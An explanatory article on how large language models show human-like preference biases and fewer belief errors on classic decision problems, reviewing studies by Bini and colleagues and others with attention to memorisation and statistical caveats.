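# Biases of AI language models in preferences and in probability judgement, and what they mean for financial decisions

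## How preferences differ from beliefs, and what counts as an error in each

Large language models are programs that learn to continue text by training on very large collections of it. Companies then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People ask them how much to put into shares or which insurance to buy. Banks and financial technology firms are starting to use them in customer service, financial advice and risk assessment (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025, *Behavioral Economics of AI*). Economists and psychologists have therefore begun to test these models with questions that earlier researchers used to expose irrational choices in people. The models' answers often fail to meet the textbook standards of rational decision too.

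Some of these misses are *preference-based biases*, where the model is given the probabilities but departs from the standard in how it values outcomes, risks or delays. Others are *belief errors*, where the model gives a probability, a forecast or a degree of confidence that the evidence and the rules of probability do not support. The distinction is much older than language models and also applies to people. Suppose two people refuse to fly. One knows the accident rate but cannot bear the thought of a crash, while the other believes that one flight in a thousand crashes. Only the second person is wrong about the accident rate.

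### A standard for each ingredient

A decision depends on what someone wants and what they think is likely, and economic theory has a separate standard for each. Under the usual standards, which Bini and colleagues adopt, a rational agent maximizes expected utility and updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule.

*Expected utility* is the rule of choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average of the utility of its outcomes:

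EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

Here the x's are the possible outcomes, the p's are their probabilities, and u is a function that turns an amount of money into its worth to this person. The rule allows u to have almost any shape, so two people can value the same gamble differently and both satisfy the standard. Suppose someone has no other money and her utility is the square root of her wealth. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is also the utility of $25, so she would swap the gamble for any sure sum above $25. An *expected-value maximiser*, who looks only at the average payoff and ignores risk, would want at least $50.

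*Bayes' rule* gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has come in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It is often a base rate, such as the share of borrowers who default. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The resulting probability is the *Bayesian benchmark*. It does not depend on taste, so two people with the same prior and the same reading of the evidence must arrive at the same number.

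### One violation of each standard

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine that they had received $1,000 on top of whatever they owned. They could now take another $500 for certain, or an even chance of another $1,000. Most took the sure $500. A second problem began with a gift of $2,000 and offered a sure loss of $500 or an even chance of losing $1,000. This time most people gambled. But the two problems are the same problem:

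| Starting gift | Final gain with the sure option | Final gain with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000, at even odds |
| $2,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 or $2,000, at even odds |

If W is what the person already owned, the comparison under expected utility is between u(W + 1,500) and ½u(W + 1,000) + ½u(W + 2,000) in both problems. A risk-averse person can take the sure option twice and a risk-seeking person can gamble twice, but switching violates expected utility unless the person is exactly indifferent. An expected-value maximiser, for example, is indifferent because every option in the table is worth $1,500 on average. Kahneman and Tversky gave the two problems to different groups, so the reversal they found is between the majority choices of two groups, not between one person's two choices. Bini and colleagues count only taking the sure option twice as rational,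 which assumes risk aversion, though expected utility does not require it.

The example for beliefs comes from *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973). Participants read short descriptions of men, supposedly drawn at random from the files of 100 engineers and lawyers, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, is 45, married, careful and ambitious, has no interest in politics, and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. 85 participants were told that the files covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other 86 were told that they covered 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

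Nobody knows exactly how strongly a taste for puzzles points towards engineering, and the design works without knowing it. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

O = Q × R

where Q is the odds of picking an engineer before reading anything, and R is the likelihood ratio: how much more often such a description fits an engineer than a lawyer. Both groups read the same words, so R is the same for both and cancels when we divide one group's odds by the other's:

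O(high) / O(low) = (70/30) / (30/70) = 49/9 ≈ 5.4

Raising the base rate from 30% to 70% must multiply the odds by about 5.4, whatever the description contains. Someone who would answer 50% with 30 engineers in the files has to answer about 84% with 70. The participants' average answers were 50% and 55%, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

The participants used the base rate when they had nothing else to go on. When asked about a man with no description, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote a description of a man called Dick to be useless as evidence (30, married, able, well liked by his colleagues), and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. The worthless description led people to ignore the base rate.

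This benchmark assumes that the descriptions were sampled at random. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argued in *Presentation and Content* that random sampling is crucial to whether people see the problem as one of revising a probability. A participant who suspects that the psychologists chose Jack's description deliberately has little reason to start from 30%.

### Prospect theory and other biases of preference

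*Prospect theory* is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose between gambles. People judge gains and losses from a *reference point*, usually what they have now, rather than judging their final wealth. *Diminishing sensitivity* means that each further dollar matters less the farther it is from that point. The step from $0 to $500 therefore feels bigger than the step from $500 to $1,000, for both gains and losses. *Loss aversion*, written λ, is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain, so a value of 1 means no loss aversion. *Probability weighting* replaces each probability with a decision weight that is too large for small probabilities and too small for moderate and large ones.

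Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated all this from the choices of 25 graduate students, each of whom sat through three one-hour sessions of gambles and sure sums. The median student's values were:

- for a gain of x dollars, value = x^0.88
- for a loss of x dollars, value = −2.25 × x^0.88
- for a probability p, weight = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

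λ is 2.25. The formula for gains gives a 5% chance a weight of about 13%, an even chance about 42%, and a 95% chance about 79%. When the students were asked what prize they would need to accept an even chance of losing $100, their median answer was $202. Weighting each outcome separately can lead to choosing a gamble that is worse in every respect, so the 1992 version applies the weights to cumulative probabilities, the chance of doing at least this well or at least this badly.

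The 1979 reversal follows from these numbers. Doubling an amount multiplies its value by 2^0.88, or 1.84. An even chance of losing $1,000 therefore hurts ½ × 1.84 = 0.92 times as much as a sure loss of $500, so people gamble. An even chance of winning $1,000 is worth 0.92 times as much as a sure gain of $500, so they take the sure $500. Probability weighting strengthens both preferences. Loss aversion plays no part, because all the outcomes within each problem lie on the same side of the reference point. A test can therefore find one component of prospect theory in an agent without the others.

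Together the components produce a *fourfold pattern*. People avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a loss is likely. When the probabilities are small, these preferences reverse, and the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Tversky and Kahneman found the complete pattern in 22 of their 25 students.

Three other preference-based biases appear often in tests of language models. *Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on an urn with an unknown mix. No belief about the unknown mix can explain this preference, although it may look like an error about probabilities. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red would have to believe that the chance of drawing red from the other urn is below one half. If she also prefers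 the known urn when betting on green, she would have to believe the same about green, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

*Hyperbolic discounting* is impatience that increases as a payment gets closer. For example, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Impatience alone doesn't break any rule. Someone who discounts every day of delay at the same rate will never reverse her choice in this way, however impatient she is. *Narrow framing* means judging a gamble without considering the other risks one already carries. For example, an investor frames narrowly when she rejects a fund for its volatility without asking whether it tends to rise when the rest of her portfolio falls.

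### The classic errors of belief

The example of the engineers and lawyers shows *base rate neglect*, in which people give too little weight to how common something is once they have a description of the particular case. The *conjunction fallacy* is judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. This is always wrong, because whenever both are true, each one is true. *Overconfidence* comes in at least two forms. Overprecision is giving ranges that are too narrow, so that someone's 90% ranges contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. Overestimation is thinking that one has scored better than one has.

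Sample size neglect is trusting an average of ten observations as much as an average of a thousand. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that tails is due after a run of heads. Anchoring is shifting an estimate towards an arbitrary number one has just seen. Confirmation bias is looking for evidence that fits a hypothesis instead of evidence that could refute it.

The conjunction fallacy can be detected without any outside facts, because it is a failure of *coherence*, meaning agreement among someone's own probability judgements. Detecting overprecision requires comparing those judgements with the correct answers. Coherence is a weaker requirement than agreement with the facts, since a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and wrong about everything.

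### Why a wrong belief is a plainer error than an odd preference

Probability judgements can be checked against the rules of probability or against what happens. The 49/9 ratio in the engineers problem is the same for everybody, and if a weather forecaster announces a 90% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ninety of them. Preferences have no such standard, so if a retired teacher keeps her savings in a deposit account, nobody else can prove that she values safety too much. When a model chooses for her, the preference that counts may be hers rather than the model's.

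In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the economist Barberis argues that overestimating the probability of a rare event, such as a crash, is a mistake, but that giving the event extra weight in a decision while knowing its correct probability is less clearly one. He adds that people often misread probability weighting as a matter of belief, even though the experimenters in the original studies told participants the odds.

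Expected utility can show that preferences conflict with each other, as in the 1979 pair. The economist Matthew Rabin identified a less obvious conflict in 2000, when he proved that under expected utility, a little caution about small bets implies an absurd amount of caution about large ones.

Suppose that, at any level of wealth, someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, and that an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she is richer.

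1. Her refusal means that the $110 gain would add no more utility than the $100 loss would take away. So a dollar at the top of that $210 range is worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, of a dollar at the bottom.
2. The same holds for the next $210 and the one after that. By the time she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to her today.
3. Add up this shrinking series, and every possible gain, however vast, is worth at most 210 × 11 = 2,310 of today's dollars.
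4. In the other direction each lost $210 hurts at least a tenth more than the one before. A loss of $1,680 then costs her the equivalent of about 2,400 of today's dollars.

She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion. Rabin's tighter bounds make the loss even smaller. Almost nobody has preferences like that, so a person who turns down small favourable bets whatever her wealth, but is sensible about large ones, is not maximising the expected utility of her wealth. The reasons that justify caution with a pension do not justify the same caution with a $100 bet.

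One reply to Rabin's argument is that utility could apply to income, measured from the person's current wealth, so the chain of steps never starts. But measuring from current wealth introduces a reference point, and with it most of what separates prospect theory from expected utility. Rabin suspected that loss aversion lay behind people's refusals. Giving up expected utility doesn't automatically solve the puzzle either. Safra and Segal (2008, *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*) showed that similar arguments apply to general theories that do without it.

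### What a single choice leaves open

A lottery ticket costs $5 and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning $5,000, so it pays back $2.50 on average. One buyer knows the odds but gives the prize three times its proper weight. Another weighs the prize correctly but believes the chance is 3 in 2,000. Both value the ticket at $7.50 and buy it. Someone who sees only the purchases can't tell which buyer has a strange preference and which has a false belief. Both distortions may also affect the same person. In Barberis's illustration, someone judges an event with a true probability of 0.001 to have a probability of 0.002, then gives it a weight of more than 0.002 in the decision.

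The same difficulty arises in finance. Investors may overpay for newly listed shares because they give too much weight to the small chance of owning the next Google, or because they think that chance is bigger than it is. Households that choose low insurance deductibles may likewise give too much weight to the chance of a claim, or overestimate it. Barberis concludes that beliefs could also explain the behaviour in every application of probability weighting he reviews, and that reliable data on what people believe are hard to get.

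More data of the same kind do not help separate preferences from beliefs. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) showed this using all 6.4 million starts in United States horse races from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while bets on the favourite lost 5.5%. A model of bettors who love risk and know the true odds fits this pattern perfectly, and so does a model of risk-neutral bettors who get the odds wrong.

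To test whether bettors misjudge probabilities or love risk, Snowberg and Wolfers used compound bets such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first and second horse in order. Simple bets on a 4/1 horse and on a 9/1 horse both lose about 18%. If bettors misjudge probabilities, they are equally well calibrated on both horses, and an exacta on the two should return roughly the same in either order. If they love risk, they will pay extra for the riskier order, with the 9/1 horse first, and it should return less. The prices fitted misperception better. But Snowberg and Wolfers concede in a footnote that their "misperceived" probabilities could also be decision weights, which are a kind of preference. Their test therefore shows that bettors distort probabilities rather than the value of money, but not that their beliefs are wrong.

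The evidence from lottery sales is also mixed. Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues found in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* that sales respond more to the expected value of the jackpot than to the ticket price, and do not respond to the second prize at all, which is consistent with probability weighting. But in their national survey, proxies for bias, including innumeracy and poor statistical reasoning, statistically accounted for 43% of lottery spending, so some buyers presumably do misjudge the odds.

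Belief and choice can err in opposite directions. In three laboratory experiments and a field study, Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found that people who learn about a risk from experience can overestimate a rare event when asked for its probability and still underweight it when they choose. Inferring their beliefs from their choices would wrongly suggest that they underestimate the event. This mistake can be avoided by asking for the probability and the choice separately and comparing them. A *belief-choice gap* is a difference between a model's choice and the choice implied by its own stated probability.

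### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text; Meta reports more than 15 trillion tokens for its model Llama 3. That text includes finance textbooks and papers on prospect theory, along with much ordinary talk about money. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. A *conversational model* is one that developers have tuned for dialogue in this way and that answers without extended reasoning. Developers train a *reasoning model* further on problems, often ones with checkable answers such as mathematics and programming, so that it works through a question at length before answering. Developers don't design any of these stages specifically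 to teach expected utility or Bayes' rule. Training that rewards correct answers comes closer to teaching Bayes' rule, because a probability problem usually has a correct answer and a question of taste does not.

When a model replies, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the output is in principle the same each time, and higher values spread the choice over more tokens. The same question can therefore get different answers, and experimenters use this variation in place of the variation between people. Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5 and treated every call as one participant. Some biases show up only when the answers to two problems are compared, as with the $1,000 and $2,000 gifts. In those cases they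 put both problems in a single call, so that the same participant answered both, and told the model to treat them as completely separate.

A hundred people differ in income, education and temperament, but a hundred calls to one model all use the same learned parameters, and the answers differ only through random sampling. If 95 out of 100 answers show loss aversion, the experimenter has learned quite precisely how that model responds to that wording at that temperature. A new wording could produce a different share, and another thousand calls with the old wording would not reveal this.

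## Classic psychology questions put to language models

Early studies tested one model at a time. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, recounts that Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 classic problems in 2023 and found several human-like errors. According to Bini and colleagues, Chen, Liu and colleagues found in the same year that GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices were more economically rational than people's and varied less. Chen's group tested whether some utility function could explain all of the model's choices, which is a weaker requirement than maximising expected utility. Also in 2023, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found that the intuitive errors of earlier models had largely disappeared in ChatGPT. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, repeated classic tests on the newest commercial models and did not find the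 errors that the early studies had reported.

Bini and colleagues compared twelve models and scored preferences and beliefs separately. Their main finding is that as models improve, answers about preferences show more human-like bias, while answers about beliefs become more rational.

### Sixteen questions and one prompt

The study has six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, all taken from published work in psychology and economics. The twelve models date from 2022 to 2024 and come from four families. Each family supplies a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one:

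| Family | Large | Smaller | Older |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

The prompt for ambiguity aversion is typical. It contains an instruction to treat the scenarios as completely separate, followed by a template with four fields per scenario: a choice, a confidence level between 0 and 1, an explanation of less than 50 words, and a letter indicating whether the reasoning was more intuitive or more analytical. The scenarios then follow. In Scenario A, Urn C contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and Urn U contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. The model chooses which urn to draw a ball from, and the draw pays $20 if the ball is red. Scenario B offers the same choice but pays $20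 if the ball is black.

Bini and colleagues sort each pair of choices into one of three groups. A pair is rational if it meets the standards of expected utility and Bayes' rule, a *human-like response* if it is irrational and matches the most common human answer, and an *other response* if it is neither. Taking Urn C twice counts as a human-like response.

The template puts the choice before the explanation, so the model chooses before it starts explaining. The study therefore measures what these models answer without working through the problem.

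### Answers about preferences

The table gives the percentage of answers in each group for the four large models.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity: the $1,000 and $2,000 gifts | human-like 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 100 | rational 100 |
| Loss aversion: an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 | rational 100 | human-like 66, rational 34 | human-like 88, rational 12 | rational 100 |
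| Probability weighting: a 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5, as gains and as losses | rational 92, other 8 | other 100 | other 100 | other 72, rational 28 |
| Narrow framing: a 5-minute drive to save $5 on a $15 or a $125 calculator | human-like 81, rational 19 | other 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting: $100, or $110 a day later, starting now or in 30 days | rational 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 93, rational 7 |
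| Ambiguity aversion: the two urns | human-like 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 100 | human-like 100 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six questions, Claude 3 Opus to four, and GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B to three each. That is 15 of the 24 combinations of model and question. But ambiguity aversion is the only bias all four models share, and no model's human-like answers, taken together, fit prospect theory.

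The bet in the loss aversion question gains $5 on average, but someone who weighs a loss more than about 1.1 times as heavily as an equal gain will turn it down. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B accepted it every time, so they showed no loss aversion at these stakes.

It is also debatable whether refusing is irrational. Rabin's argument about this bet applies only to someone who refuses it *at every level of wealth*. A single refusal is compatible with expected utility. If someone's utility is the logarithm of her wealth W, she should accept only if

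(W + 110) × (W − 100) > W²

which simplifies to W > 1,100. With less than $1,100 to her name she is right to refuse, and the prompt does not mention any wealth.

For probability weighting, the human pattern is to prefer the small chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, but to accept a sure loss of $5 rather than risk losing $5,000. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates reproduce it:

1. Multiplying an amount by 1,000 multiplies its value by 1,000^0.88, or about 437.
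2. The weighting formula gives a 0.1% chance a weight of about 1.4% for gains and 0.8% for losses.
3. The gamble is then worth about 6.3 times as much as the sure $5, and the risk of losing $5,000 hurts about 3.7 times as much as the sure loss.

None of the four models ever gave this combination. Without probability weighting, step 2 no longer applies and both ratios fall to 0.44. A person with diminishing sensitivity alone would therefore take the sure $5 and gamble on the loss, the reverse of the human answer. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro may have done this, since both always showed diminishing sensitivity on the question about gifts and always gave answers classed as "other" here.

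The narrow framing question is an odd fit for its label because it involves no uncertainty. The drive took 20 minutes in Tversky and Kahneman's original, and Bini and colleagues shortened it to allow for inflation. The $5 saving is the same whichever item is discounted, so a consistent shopper makes the drive for both items or for neither. Claude 3 Opus never gave the rational or the human-like answer in 100 attempts. If both consistent answers count as rational, it must have chosen to drive to save $5 on the expensive calculator but not on the cheap one. If only making both trips counts, it may have declined both, which is also consistent.

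### Does ambiguity aversion go beyond a tie-break?

The urn question produced the most uniform result in the study, and models chose the known urn more consistently than people do. In a test reported in *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019), 158 of 200 participants (79%) chose the known urn both times, compared with 100% for the models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found near-maximum ambiguity aversion in most of the models it tested, far above typical human levels.

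However, someone who thinks that red and black are equally likely in Urn U sees a 50% chance in both urns. She is indifferent, so she can choose Urn C both times without violating expected utility. Only a strict preference would violate it, and the prompt has no option for indifference. Paying $19 on Urn C and $20 on Urn U would distinguish indifference from a strict preference. The same problem affects the questions about the gifts and the 0.1% chance of $5,000, where the options are equal on average.

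The known urn is also listed first in both scenarios, and many models favour whichever option comes first. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave opinion questions to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The three models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected by chance.

The theory is also open to objection. *On rereading Savage* (2021) accepts that ambiguity aversion is clearly irrational when someone places both bets on a single draw, but argues that a violation is not obvious when the bets are on separate draws. The prompt presents the scenarios as completely separate, so the unknown mix need not be the same in both. Someone who suspects that the urn is always stacked against her could reasonably avoid it both times.

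### Answers about beliefs

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size: days with over 60% boys at two hospitals | rational 100 | rational 100 | rational 100 | rational 88, other 12 |
| Sample size: average height of 25 or 100 men | rational 100 | rational 100 | rational 100 | human-like 100 |
| Sample size: 9 draws from a small urn or 15 from a large one | human-like 100 | rational 100 | rational 100 | rational 100 |
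| Base rate neglect: Jack, with 70 or 30 engineers | rational 100 | other 90, human-like 10 | rational 100 | rational 100 |
| Conjunction fallacy: Linda | rational 100 | rational 100 | rational 100 | rational 100 |
| Gambler's fallacy: a fair coin after heads | rational 100 | rational 100 | rational 100 | rational 100 |
| Confirmation bias: which cards to turn over | rational 100 | rational 100 | rational 100 | human-like 76, rational 24 |
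| Anchoring: African countries in the UN, after a random 10 or 65 | rational 100 | human-like 57, rational 43 | rational 100 | human-like 100 |
| Overprecision: 90% ranges for 20 facts | rational 51, human-like 49 | rational 99, other 1 | rational 100 | human-like 100 |
| Overestimation: own score on an investment quiz | rational 100 | rational 100 | rational 100 | human-like 100 |

By the study's count, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions rationally, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus eight each, and Llama 3 70B five. GPT-4's 51% on the ranges is not statistically different from 50%, so it isn't included in GPT-4's eight.

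The hospital question asks which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, records more days when over 60% of the babies born are boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because the percentage of boys varies more in small samples. If boys and girls are equally likely, the smaller hospital should have about 55 such days a year and the larger one about 25.

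Claude 3 Opus answered the question about Jack wrongly all 100 times, but only 10 of those answers neglected the base rate as people do. A user who corrected for that human mistake would have corrected for the wrong error in the other 90. Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi had noticed such errors in 2024. As Avena and colleagues describe their study, many of the models' wrong answers came from miscalculation, or from sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and did not match any human bias.

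Several belief questions are easier for a model than they were for people. Kahneman and Tversky showed each participant only one of the two mixes of engineers and lawyers, while the models are given both in one prompt, which makes the change in the base rate obvious. A model can also meet the benchmark by ignoring Jack's description and repeating the stated 70% and 30%, because the odds for those two answers differ by exactly the required factor of 49/9. The anchoring question also puts both random numbers in one prompt, so a model can avoid any measured anchoring by giving the same estimate twice.

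The overconfidence questions partly test knowledge. Those on overprecision cover facts such as the height of Everest and the year Bell patented the telephone. A model whose training text included these facts can give very narrow ranges and still be right. The investment quiz has ten multiple-choice questions, and a model that gets all ten right cannot overestimate its score. Good results on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a model is well calibrated when it doesn't know the answer, as with most financial forecasts.

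### How far the results support a trend

In 52 of the 64 combinations in the two tables, all 100 answers fell into the same group, so repeating the question added very little information. The study tests the conjunction fallacy only with the Linda problem, so its significance tests for single questions cannot show that a model would avoid the fallacy in general.

This matters most for the comparisons between models. Bini and colleagues estimated how the chance of each kind of answer changes from older models to large recent ones, and from smaller recent models to large recent ones. The table gives these changes in percentage points, adjusted for differences between model families, with standard errors in brackets.

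| | Older to newer | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences: rational | −23.1 (11.6) | −33.1 (9.1) |
| Preferences: human-like | +27.3 (12.6) | +21.6 (13.2) |
| Beliefs: rational | +40.9 (12.5) | +23.9 (9.0) |
| Beliefs: human-like | −33.3 (10.2) | −15.7 (7.3) |

The study reports every change as significant at the 5% level except the rise in human-like preferences with model size. Its standard errors account for correlation between answers to the same question. But the usual threshold for significance, an estimate about 1.96 times its standard error, assumes many questions, and the study has only six on preferences and ten on beliefs. Kraishan, with only five items per bias, used a stricter test because the standard one overstates significance with so few items.

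A similar correction raises the threshold to about 2.57 for six questions and 2.26 for ten. Both generation effects on preferences, at 2.0 and 2.2 times their standard errors, are then below the threshold, as is the drop in human-like beliefs with size. The gains in rational beliefs with generation and size remain above it, as does the fall in rational preferences with size. This rough check suggests that the improvement in beliefs is better established than the decline in preferences.

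The pattern is clear within individual model families. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two belief questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Across all three generations and sizes, Gemini models were 23 percentage points less likely than OpenAI's to answer preference questions rationally, and Llama models were 25 percentage points less likely than OpenAI's to answer belief questions rationally.

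Weaker models may have "rational" preferences only because they tend to repeat the same letter. In the question about gifts, the sure option is B in both scenarios, and choosing B twice counts as rational. In the discounting question, choosing the same letter twice counts as consistent. A model that always writes B would pass both without comparing the options, and a better model that responds to the wording would look less rational. Reversing the order of the options in one of the two scenarios would show how often this happens.

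The study's distinction between large and small models is also imprecise. Meta publishes the size of its models, but the figures for the large OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models are unofficial estimates. The study treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although GPT-4o scores slightly higher on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge (88.7 against 86.5). Newer models differ from older ones in training data, architecture and fine-tuning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback makes preferences more human-like and that more data and computing power make beliefs more accurate. They found a similar split between preferences and beliefs in forecasting and stock-chart tasks. Telling models to act as rational investors had only a modest effect.

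### The problem of famous questions

*Machine Psychology* (2023) criticized many such studies for copying published questions word for word, because the model may simply reproduce answers it saw in training. It also warned that small changes in wording can greatly change the output, and recommended using many varied versions of each task.

The objection is especially serious for a study that compares preferences with beliefs, because memory alone could produce the difference. Anyone who writes about Linda explains that "bank teller" is the right answer. Articles about the $1,000 and $2,000 gifts report that most people take the sure gain and gamble on the loss, but these choices have no single right answer. A model that had learned only this literature would look rational about beliefs and human-like about preferences.

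*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that the models could recall the items, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. Those questionnaires do not contain decision problems, so this is only indirect evidence that models remember the sixteen questions. Changing the questions is a better way to test for that.

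**Beliefs.** Avena and colleagues rewrote well-known probability paradoxes, keeping the structure but changing the story. They tested models from eight companies, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, each with and without extended reasoning. The models were almost perfect on the originals, except on Simpson's paradox. On the rewritten versions their performance fell by over 20% on average, and models without extended reasoning did worst. Some of the stronger models recognised the original paradox in the rewritten version, so the drop may understate how much models depend on familiar wording.

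One rewritten problem changes the answer as well. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another, and she should switch. In the new version the doors hide a car and two sheep, and she wants one particular "golden" sheep, which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. She picks a door, the host opens another that hides a sheep, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. There are two possibilities:

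- If the golden sheep is behind her door, the host had to show the ordinary sheep.
- If the car is behind her door, he could have shown either sheep, so he had a one-half chance of showing the ordinary one.

The golden sheep is therefore twice as likely as the car to be behind her door, so she should stay, but several models gave the wrong answer, that she should switch.

The sharpest contrast comes from *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026), which tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. Jev answered a classic conjunction problem correctly 500 times out of 500. On an edited version with a different person, job and activist group, it was wrong 500 times out of 500, with an average confidence of about 95%. On 30 more conjunction problems written for the study, Jev got 54% of the answers wrong. It was always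 right on eleven of them and always wrong on nine.

Imperatrice and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove memorisation, and a model built for quick decisions may be more fragile than one that can reason at length. Still, anyone who tested Jev only on the famous problem would have concluded that it never commits the conjunction fallacy.

**Preferences.** The evidence from new questions is more favourable to the original finding here. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) wrote 140,000 new choices between a standard and a premium product. Some prompts described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others as a routine replacement, while the products and prices stayed the same. Like people, all twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the premium product more often when the purchase was described as a treat or an upgrade. The average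 model was more than twice as likely to choose it than when the purchase was described as a routine replacement. Larger models were not reliably less affected.

In theory, a pleasurable setting changes people's choices by making them care more about quality and less about price. Sun and colleagues could test for these changes in ten of the models, and found both in only 26% of the combinations of model and setting. So the models often made the same choice as people without showing both changes.

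Two other studies suggest that human-like answers can go beyond recall. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave models three options instead of the usual two, so that they would not know the scenarios, and reported that prospect theory emerges in their choices. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) asked models whether someone had broken a rule in stories that appeared online only after the models' training had ended. Their judgements still followed people's, although judging rules is a different task from choosing between gambles.

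A preference result can also depend on the wording of a single question. When Imperatrice and colleagues described the outcomes in a classic framing problem as losses instead of gains, the probability that Jev gave the risky option rose by an average of 34 percentage points, a shift in the same direction as in people. In their edited version of the problem, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points.

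### Newer models on other questions

Kraishan's study challenges the split most directly. It tests seven models from four families, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. Each scenario has a neutral version and one with a feature that should not affect the answer, such as an arbitrary number. The score is the shift in the model's answer between the two versions, as a share of the answer scale, and it is positive if the answer shifts in the same direction as people's answers do.

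| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Availability | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |

Anchoring, a belief error, is the only bias that has the same direction in the models as in people. On framing and loss aversion, which concern preferences, all seven models show the opposite of the human bias. On the sixteen questions, by contrast, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had shown no anchoring and had always reversed their choice between the two gifts.

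With only five scenarios per bias, the stricter test confirms two of these results, anchoring and framing. The size of the loss aversion effect varies widely between scenarios. Kraishan also notes that the benchmark's original study found biases in the human direction in earlier models, but cannot say whether the models, the choice of scenarios or the scoring explains the difference. One suggestion is that newer models behave more like expected-value maximisers, which would produce the negative score for loss aversion.

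Direct measurements of loss aversion fit that suggestion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimates a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) between 0.88 and 1.59 across its models, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 2.25 for Tversky and Kahneman's students. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares reasoning models with conversational ones on risky choices, which the sixteen-question study could not do because all its models were conversational.

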